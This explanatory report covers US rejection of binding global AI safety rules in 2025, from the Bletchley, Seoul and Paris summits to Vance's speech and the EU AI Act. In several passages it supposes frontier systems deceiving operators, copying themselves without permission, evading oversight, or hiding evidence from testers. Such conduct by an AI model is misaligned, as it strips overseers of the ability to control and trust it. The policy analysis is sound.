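# The Trump administration and international AI safety rules: the 2025 position and the arguments for and against binding global regulation

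## What binding AI rules are and where the United States stood before 2025

The global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) includes every international arrangement that guides the technology, from a shared research report to an enforceable limit on what companies may build. Governments held their first summit on AI safety in 2023, and within two years they openly disagreed about what such meetings should achieve. In 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump rejected multilateral regulation of AI safety, meaning rules that many states agree on together, usually through a standing body such as the United Nations (UN). That same year, UN officials, many governments and a large group of scientists asked for common rules, and some of them wanted those rules to be legally binding. US officials used "global governance" more narrowly than most, to mean centralized control by an international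 body, so the two sides were not always arguing about the same thing.

Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. One worry is misuse, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, where a system might deceive the people who run it, or copy itself and keep operating without their permission.

A rule is binding if a treaty or law obliges a state or company to follow it. Declarations, principles and voluntary pledges, which lawyers call soft law, impose no such duty. International measures range from scientific reports to treaties with inspectors, with several steps in between.

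### From shared science to inspection

The weakest instrument is a scientific report. Governments ask scientists to set out the evidence, and each government draws its own conclusions, with no obligation to act. For AI, this is the International AI Safety Report. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, it began at the 2023 summit as a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The early 2026 edition, as described in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, methods for testing it, and gaps in the evidence.

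A voluntary pledge goes a step further because its signatories promise to do something. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out how it measures the risks of its models, the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and what it will do to stay below that threshold. It also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. But each company sets its own threshold, with outside advice "as appropriate", and breaks no law if it later ignores that threshold. Bengio welcomed the pledge and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

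Four developers agreed at the 2023 summit to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the British testers that access. This is one press report from about half a year after the summit, and it doesn't prove that pledges fail, but it does illustrate their weakness, since the testers had only a promise to rely on.

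Technical standards are voluntary, but they can become binding if a regulator writes them into a rule. For example, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives organizations a common, voluntary method for finding and handling the risks of their AI systems. In Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), President Joe Biden told officials to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and then to take steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

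National law is binding from the start, and it can apply to firms headquartered in other countries. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, although the United States never agreed to it.

A treaty binds the states that join it, and each state must then make its own companies comply. One example is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the Biden administration signed in September 2024. The strongest instrument is a treaty that also lets the parties verify one another's compliance, as inspectors do for chemical weapons. For AI, treaties with inspections exist only as drafts.

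This order ranks legal force and nothing else. A vague treaty may change less in practice than a precise pledge that a company keeps.

### How the United States joins a treaty

In international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that US law uses the word more narrowly, for agreements that have gone through the Senate.

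The United States joins a treaty in three steps. First, a member of the executive branch negotiates and signs the text. The Senate then votes on a resolution of ratification. The resolution's standard opening, given in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), requires two-thirds of the senators present to agree. Finally, the president ratifies the treaty, in most modern cases by exchanging or depositing a formal document. Neither the signature nor the Senate's vote is enough to make the United States a party. Arthur Rynearson, in an interview on the U.S. Senate's website, calls the vote a necessary but not a sufficient condition, because the president may still decline to ratify after the Senate consents. Senators can also attach conditions, such as a reservation limiting the country's obligations, and the president cannot ratify without accepting them.

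With all 100 senators present, 34 can block a treaty. Each main party usually holds more seats than that, so a binding AI treaty would in practice need votes from both.

An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but the president does not submit it to the Senate, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*. For some of these agreements, the president gets Congress's approval through the normal legislative process, which does not require the two-thirds Senate vote needed for a treaty. The Constitution does not mention executive agreements, but Mulligan notes that most American international commitments do not go through the treaty procedure.

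A president who wanted to bind the country on AI could therefore try to avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule, but avoiding Congress altogether would be harder. Many agreements bind the United States towards other countries but are not "self-executing", which means American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to put them into effect. An agreement that limited how private companies train their models would probably need such a law.

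Presidents also sign texts that create no legal obligation and leave existing law unchanged, though according to Mulligan these may still carry moral and political incentives to comply. The main international AI texts that the Biden administration supported at the summits and in the UN General Assembly were nonbinding.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the General Assembly

The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, as did the European Union. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that cooperation is the best way to deal with them.

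Their commitments were modest. They would build a shared understanding of the evidence, support a research network and develop safety policies at home, and they accepted that those policies might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration recommends that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a phrase that would also fit in a Trump administration speech. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group met leading developers to discuss testing. It consisted of the European Union and ten countries, including the United States but not China.

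The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects three texts signed there. Leaders of ten countries, again including the United States, and of the European Union signed a declaration and a statement on safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed a longer statement the next day. China sent representatives to Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but its name is not on any of the three texts.

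The ministers at Seoul were more specific than the Bletchley signatories had been. They named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, whether through deception or unauthorized self-copying. They also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. Binding rules could be built on such thresholds, but the ministers had not yet set any.

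The summits left behind some working institutions. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models and researches their safety. The United States set up its own soon after. In Seoul, leaders declared a "shared ambition" to link such bodies in an international network. Ministers expected the institutes to share test data and develop testing guidelines together. The Trump administration renamed the American institute, but the institute was still convening the network in March 2026, according to Brookings.

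On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The United States had drafted it and, its representative said, discussed it with more than 120 countries. The resolution passed without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors, not including China. By the day of adoption, China and 122 other countries had joined as co-sponsors, DW reported in *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, said that all 193 members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us".

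The UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers only non-military AI and gives much of its space to helping poorer countries gain access to the technology. On safety, it "encourages" states to promote testing and risk management before and after a system comes into use, each under its own "national regulatory and governance approaches". Its firmest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. This is close to a prohibition, but the resolution is not binding, so a state that kept using such systems would break no new rule.

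### Biden's order and Trump's replacement

The only binding requirement the United States had adopted was domestic. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

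Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

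The section required only reporting, and it created no licensing scheme and gave officials no power to halt a training run. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used in cyber attacks. The United States was thus willing to reach across borders through its own companies more than a year before it objected to Europe doing so by law.

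Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through a section of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The better-known Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", followed three days later. It directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy (Federal Register, 2025).

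Trump's order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this policy and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It did not replace the old reporting duty with a new one. The order does not mention international rules, which the United States later argued against.

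The legal change abroad in January 2025 was therefore small. Biden had told his Secretary of State to help build "a strong international framework" for AI by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those of American companies, and by developing common regulatory principles for foreign nations. Those principles could have led to similar national laws, but he did not order anyone to negotiate a treaty limiting AI. Apart from its signature on the Council of Europe convention, his administration's main achievements abroad were declarations, and the next president could end the reporting duty it had created at home.

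The larger change was in what American officials would promote. Biden's order committed the government to advancing AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". In September 2025 the United States told the UN Security Council that it rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted how different this sounded from the American tone at the Council's previous AI debate, which the United States had hosted less than a year earlier. Yet the declarations and the resolution that Biden's diplomats had supported did not provide for centralized control either.

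## The Paris summit of February 2025

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance went to Paris for the third AI summit. France and India co-chaired it at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The hosts called it the AI Action Summit and used it partly to promote French industry. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. Euronews (2025) noted that the British and Korean summits had concentrated on potential harms, whereas France presented itself as open for business.

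By the end of the second day, the United States and Britain had declined to sign the leaders' statement, and Vance had given the new administration's first full account of its objections to AI regulation.

### A statement without obligations

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists its signatories' six priorities: wider access to AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and better coordination of international governance.

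Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, models and training. The signatories welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency planned to launch on 10 April, according to Climate Action. They recognized the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on the job market. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had already endorsed in the Global Digital Compact.

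The text created no legal duty. It records what the signatories affirmed, recognized and underlined, but it sets no limit on what a company may build and provides no way to check compliance. The EU's member states approved it by written procedure four days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), which announced the result, is headed "Approval of an NBI", where NBI is the EU's abbreviation for a non-binding instrument.

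Safety takes up one short paragraph of the Paris statement. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, the spread of false or manipulated content). Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready before the French summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention biological weapons, systems that evade human oversight, or the scientific report that Bengio led.

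Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives the usual count of 61 signatory countries, including China, India, Japan and Canada. Climate Action also counts 61 countries and adds the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 63. The list that the French presidency released on the day numbers 58 states but includes Estonia twice, so it names only 57, along with organizations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. The other countries probably signed later.

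### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States gave no formal reason. Reuters reported that the US did not immediately explain its decision, and the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, wrote that it had declined to set out its reasons. According to Alliance News, the United States had reportedly raised concerns about wording that included "sustainable and inclusive AI". A commentary in Worldcrunch also identified that phrase as the commitment Vance's delegation refused to back.

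The statement's themes are a likelier explanation for the US refusal to sign than fear of binding rules, which cannot directly explain it because the text was not binding. The signatories endorsed environmental goals and gender equality and gave the UN a central place, while Trump had called in January for AI free of "engineered social agendas". This is an inference, though. The United States signed the New Delhi summit's text a year later, so the refusal did not become a fixed policy.

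Britain said it had not signed because the text was too weak. A government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Baroness Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated these criticisms in July in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. She wrote that her government still intended to introduce AI legislation, which would have to fit "a broader global approach to AI security".

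The British complaint fits the text, which is vague on governance and barely covers security. But Britain had hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, which also left nearly everything to national policy, so vagueness alone had not been an obstacle before. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Downing Street also said, less specifically, that the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). It denied following the American lead, and BusinessCloud quoted a spokesperson as saying, "This isn't about the US."

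### Vance's four priorities

The US government gave no official explanation, so the best guide to American thinking is Vance's speech on the morning of 11 February. It lasted about fifteen minutes and, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), never mentioned the summit statement. Vance made four main points, each dependent on premises he mostly did not defend.

**American AI as the standard.** Vance wanted American AI to remain "the gold standard" and the United States to be the preferred partner of countries adopting AI. He said the United States had every component of the technology, from chip design to applications, and that the administration would make sure companies built the most powerful systems there with American chips. He warned other governments against cheap, subsidized technology from "authoritarian regimes". He said a country that buys it chains itself to a master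 that wants to seize its information infrastructure. Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, took these as warnings to China, which Vance did not name.

Two premises here are that an authoritarian rival would take the lead if American development slowed, and that other countries are safer relying on the United States than on anyone else. If both are true, international rules should encourage trade in American systems and keep the technology from adversaries. Vance asked for such rules, saying that the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. He also wanted allies to help protect American chips and models from theft and misuse. A safety agreement that included China would be hard to reconcile with this plan.

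The second premise is open to doubt. Colli (2025) argues in *J.D. Vance and the Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence* that full control by one "incumbent" brings its own risks, starting with the temptation to justify that control as being "for the good of mankind". Vance was similarly suspicious of incumbent companies.

Vance said that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He credited America's open regulatory environment with drawing in investment, and cited a forecast that over half of the roughly $700 billion spent on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States. The forecast does not isolate the effect of regulation, because the country also has deep capital markets and the leading chip designers. Vance also complained about the cost of European digital law and suspected established firms of seeking safety rules for their own benefit.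 He concluded that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

Hardly anyone defends regulation they consider excessive, so the dispute is over which rules are excessive. President Emmanuel Macron of France also called for less red tape while arguing for "trustworthy AI", DW reported. Vance's warning against excessive regulation is an argument against international safety rules only if one assumes that rules written this early will usually do more harm than good.

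Vance promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' right to free speech. He said governments, businesses and nonprofits had advanced "ahistorical social agendas" through AI, and recalled image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He objected to European rules on misinformation on similar grounds, arguing that stopping adults from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation is very different from stopping a predator from reaching a child online.

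Vance's argument assumes that whoever decides which AI outputs are safe can also decide which opinions are acceptable. This is a serious worry for rules about content. Officials have to define misinformation before they can act against it, and some governments would define it as criticism of themselves. A worldwide standard would need agreement from both China and countries with strong protections for speech. The Paris signatories had promised more work on "information integrity", the area where Vance feared censorship.

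The objection is much weaker against other safety rules. Testers can check whether a model helps people make a pathogen, and a company can report a large training run, without anyone judging an opinion. Vance did not name a law that had required the images he mocked, so they are poor evidence about regulation. His promise of unbiased AI also raises the problem he described, because a government must decide what counts as bias to guarantee it.

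Vance said that AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". He said that almost all of its most immediate uses, from law to manufacturing, supplemented Americans' work, and he expected higher wages and better benefits to follow. He promised training in schools and a "seat at the table" for workers in major federal policy decisions. If AI mainly complements labour, governments have no reason to slow it down to protect jobs, either individually or jointly.

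But "never" is a forecast about systems nobody has built yet, and Vance gave no evidence for it. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in his statement on the summit that powerful AI could bring the largest change to the global labour market in human history. He wanted governments to measure the effects first and eventually adopt policies that share the gains. Even if Amodei is right, most of the remedies, such as taxes and retraining, are matters for national governments, so this disagreement has less bearing on international rules than the other three.

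### What Vance said about safety

Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He later said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end, he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

Some of the coverage went beyond these words. BusinessCloud reported that Vance said pro-growth policies should take priority over safety. He did call for pro-growth policies, but the transcript does not show him ranking them above safety. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) described a vision that put innovation above international accords, although Vance had asked for certain kinds of international regimes. Fortune ran an Associated Press report, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of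 the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025), under a headline that ends "We have to cut red tape and we will", which is not in the transcript either.

The reporters were right about the emphasis, though. Sanger noted that Vance spent no time on guardrails against abuse of the technology. Admirers heard the speech much the same way, and The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, praised his plan to out-innovate "safety first" nations. Vance discussed in detail only the dangers of theft, surveillance, propaganda and censorship, mostly by hostile states. He did not discuss accidents or loss of control, and he proposed no tests for American models. His qualification therefore allowed the administration to pursue a safety policy but did not commit it to one.

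### Critics and defenders

The people most worried about the dangers of advanced AI thought the summit had gone wrong before Vance spoke. Amodei called it a "missed opportunity" and told Euronews that several topics needed "greater focus and urgency" given the pace of the technology. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI and the economic transition. Vance's first priority was close to the first of these, so the two men disagreed less about American leadership than about whether it leaves room for governments to deal with the risks. Amodei runs one of the leading AI companies, and Vance is suspicious of incumbents who ask for rules, but the statement's omissions, which anyone can check, support Amodei's complaint.

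The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, went further and urged governments not to sign, according to CSIS. A government's decision not to sign therefore did not necessarily mean that it opposed safety rules.

A range of critics objected strongly to the refusals themselves, Computer Weekly reported. Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India, the summit's co-chair, had called for "collective global efforts" on AI governance in his own speech, according to PMO India (2025). But when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, met Vance that afternoon, she praised his optimism and did not mention their differences on strategy, Sanger reported.

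Vance's defenders were mostly American advocates of free markets. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution and a statement of "permissionless innovation", the principle that developers may release a new technology without prior approval and the law deals with harms as they appear. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

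R Street's principle is more precise than Vance's word "excessive" because it puts the burden of proof on the regulator, who must show that a technology is harmful before restricting it. Under a strict precautionary principle, the developer must first show that the technology is safe. Which works better depends largely on what can happen while people are gathering the proof.

### When waiting for evidence is cheap

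The case for waiting to regulate AI starts with how little anyone knows about it. In an interview with AEI, a Washington think tank, the researcher Bronwyn Howell warned of guarding against things that were never going to be harmful, because nobody yet understands well what AI could do or when harm might come. Her interviewer added that early proposals for guardrails seemed to rest on technologists' "guesstimates" rather than on a scientific approach or testing. A mistaken rule also does harm that is hard to see, because nobody can count the products that firms never built.

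Mistakes in a treaty are especially hard to correct because many governments have to agree to the change. If states agreed on a limit based on computing power, such as the 10^26 operations in Biden's reporting rule, developers might learn to build equally capable models with less computation, and the limit would no longer cover the systems it was meant for.

Waiting also allows irreversible harm to happen in the meantime. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the irreversible harm it would do during the delay, and C the lasting loss from a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. If the rule would prevent the harm, waiting is better when p × H is smaller than (1 − p) × C. With a probability of 1 in 100, acting now makes sense only if H is more than 99 times as large as C. A flaw in a consumer product rarely comes near that ratio, but an engineered pandemic could far exceed it.

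Howell objects that nobody knows p. That is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but it doesn't by itself favour waiting, because someone who can't estimate p also can't say it is negligible.

Waiting does little damage when harm shows up quickly, stays small at first and is easy to repair. The image generators fit this description because users could see the fault, and a company can change such a product without leaving lasting damage. The steam engine, which Vance compared to AI, fits less clearly because boiler explosions kill people. But they kill only those nearby, and engineers can study the wreckage before they build the next boiler.

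Waiting is much riskier when the first clear evidence would itself be a disaster. A single attack with a biological weapon could kill many people, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall every copy. Loss of control is even harder to handle by waiting, because a system able to deceive its testers could hide the evidence governments were waiting for.

The podcast episode *How Should We Regulate Rapidly Changing AI Technologies?* (Trager, 2024) discusses whether regulation can keep pace with technological change. This is harder for international rules than for national ones, because governments that wait for evidence before negotiating then need more time to draft and ratify a treaty. Work on a treaty therefore has to begin earlier than work on a national law for both to take effect on the same day, even though a treaty is harder to correct if it turns out to be wrong.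 Governments could ease this conflict by agreeing early on the procedure and leaving the technical limits to an annex that the parties can update.

Good design can reduce the drawbacks of regulating early. An article in the New Statesman (2025) argued that well-designed regulation can speed up adoption and innovation, much as environmental rules encouraged cleaner technologies. It recommended broad principles over detailed rules. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that rules can only slow an industry down. But officials who write AI rules are often unsure what to measure, a problem that pollution regulators usually don't have.

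Waiting for better evidence also helps only if someone collects it. Developers hold many of the relevant test results and have commercial reasons to keep some of them private. The reporting duty that Trump revoked had required companies to share such results with the government without limiting what they could build. Anyone who wants to wait for better evidence has a reason to support such duties, even if they oppose limits on development.

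Vance did not apply his preference for waiting consistently. He promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", which means restricting a technology before it causes harm. He accepted precaution against hostile states, where he considered the danger obvious, but did not explain why the same reasoning could never apply to a dangerous model built by an American company.

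## European AI law and the American objections to it

By the time Vance criticized European regulation in Paris, the European Union (EU) had already passed the AI Act, which binds American developers of frontier AI. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. The other binding instrument is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty from the Council of Europe, which is larger than the EU and separate from it. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. Only the AI Act is in operation so far, and it is the one American officials tried to change in 2025.

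### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems in fields such as recruitment, credit and medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products.

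Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Developers who release a model under an open licence may be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model poses a "systemic risk", according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

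The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. Developers of these models have extra duties under Article 55, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyber attack. Regulators will look at risks including chemical and biological incidents and loss of human control, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. These are close to the two dangers that ministers named at Seoul in 2024, but developers now have a legal duty to assess and reduce them.

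The Act requires developers to manage the risks of their models, but it does not cap model size or require a licence before training. Its effect depends heavily on what regulators accept as adequate risk management.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to settle that. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, according to King & Spalding's *No stop the clock for the EU AI Act* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but those that follow neither the code nor an official European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to Article 55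 as quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Like the voluntary commitments that companies made at Seoul, the safety chapter lets each developer write its own framework and set its own criteria for acceptable risk. But a regulator can now ask to see the framework and penalize a company whose measures fall short of the law.

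The Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap rises to 7% or €35 million for practices that the Act bans. A developer with a turnover of $100 billion could therefore be fined up to $3 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

### How the law reaches American firms

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Lawyers call this extraterritorial effect. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there to deal with the authorities. American companies can avoid the Act by keeping their models off the EU market, but few large ones want to give up a market of about 450 million people.

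Scholars call the spread of European rules through the market the "Brussels effect". It is stronger for AI models than for most products because a developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, whereas a carmaker can fit different parts for different countries. If European law leads a developer to test its model for biological risks or guard the model's weights more carefully, American users get the same model.

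Americans who object to European AI rules have a point about consent, since their voters did not elect the lawmakers whose rules may shape a model built in California. But every government sets conditions for products sold in its territory, as American regulators do for foreign medicines and aircraft. The objection is stronger when a European rule affects what an American company does at home than when it affects only the version of a model that Europeans use.

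### The letter and the trade threats

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, asking them not to adopt the code as it then stood. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported the letter on 25 April. A spokesman confirmed the next day that the Commission had received it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025).

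The letter is not public, and its contents are known only through press reports. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that the mission called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act unless it addressed American concerns (*US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, The Star, 2025). *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a detailed commentary accompanying the request, which sought a more flexible and less prescriptive code that kept closer to the Act, protected trade secrets better and clarified its relationship to copyright law. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* went further and said the mission had insisted on withdrawal. A list of amendments fits better with an objection to that draft than with a demand for withdrawal.

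Many companies had made similar requests about the code. The request to suspend the Act was much more ambitious, since the EU would have to stop carrying out a law that its parliament and governments had passed.

Trump made his trade threats in public. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*, he told officials to consider tariffs against governments that impose discriminatory taxes, fines or regulations on American technology companies. On 25 August he threatened on social media to put "substantial additional Tariffs" on countries with digital taxes or digital market rules, and to restrict their access to American chips. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including Mistral.

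These threats mainly concerned digital taxes and two other EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms. None was specifically about frontier AI safety, but European officials could still reasonably fear that a large fine under the AI Act would bring the same response.

### Why the EU delayed part of the Act

The code of practice was due on 2 May 2025 and came out about ten weeks late. Kroet's (2025) *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* reports that an official in the Commission's AI Office blamed the delay on requests for a longer consultation and saw no change in American companies' attitude since Trump took office. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* cites heavy lobbying by large technology firms, many other criticisms, and the American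 letter as context for the delay. The letter arrived only weeks before the deadline, which was already at risk. Publishers also objected to the draft because they thought it violated copyright law.

Some European lawmakers had suspected American influence on the code before the mission wrote. In March, negotiators of the Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "entirely voluntary" for the most powerful models. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) said this contradicted what they had agreed. Fortune (2025) reported that they worried about lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration. They knew the legislation well, so their suspicion deserves some weight, but it doesn't show why the drafters changed the text.

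The more important delay came through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems just before they were due to apply. The requirements will now apply to systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned.

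Lawmakers explained the delay in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. Without standards, a company may know that its system must be "accurate" or "robust" but not which tests will satisfy a regulator. In the summer of 2025, Virkkunen had already linked a possible delay to the state of the standards, according to Out-Law News, so the Commission did not invent this reason after the event.

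European businesses also wanted more time. On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips were among the companies behind the appeal. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported that a group of member states also sought a delay and that Poland proposed a possible pause.

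The argument that the United States influenced the EU rests mostly on timing. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman said there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025). Trump made his tariff threat in August, and the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November. That month the Financial Times reported a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about adjustments to the Act. Washington was therefore part of the discussion, but we cannot infer from these talks what the EU would have done without them.

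The contents of the Omnibus are better evidence of the EU's motives than its timing, and they mostly suggest that American pressure was not the main cause. The American mission objected mainly to the code for general-purpose models, so an EU yielding mainly to that pressure would probably have relaxed the rules for those models first. But the duties on those models took effect in August 2025 and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, both on schedule. The EU delayed the rules for high-risk uses, which affect banks, manufacturers and public bodies across Europe. It also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

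The EU made smaller concessions that American developers could welcome. Providers of generative AI already on the market got four more months to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content. The EU also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act. Kroet had described such approval as a possible next step for the code. The reason given in the recitals is that the codes have limited legal effect and don't need it.

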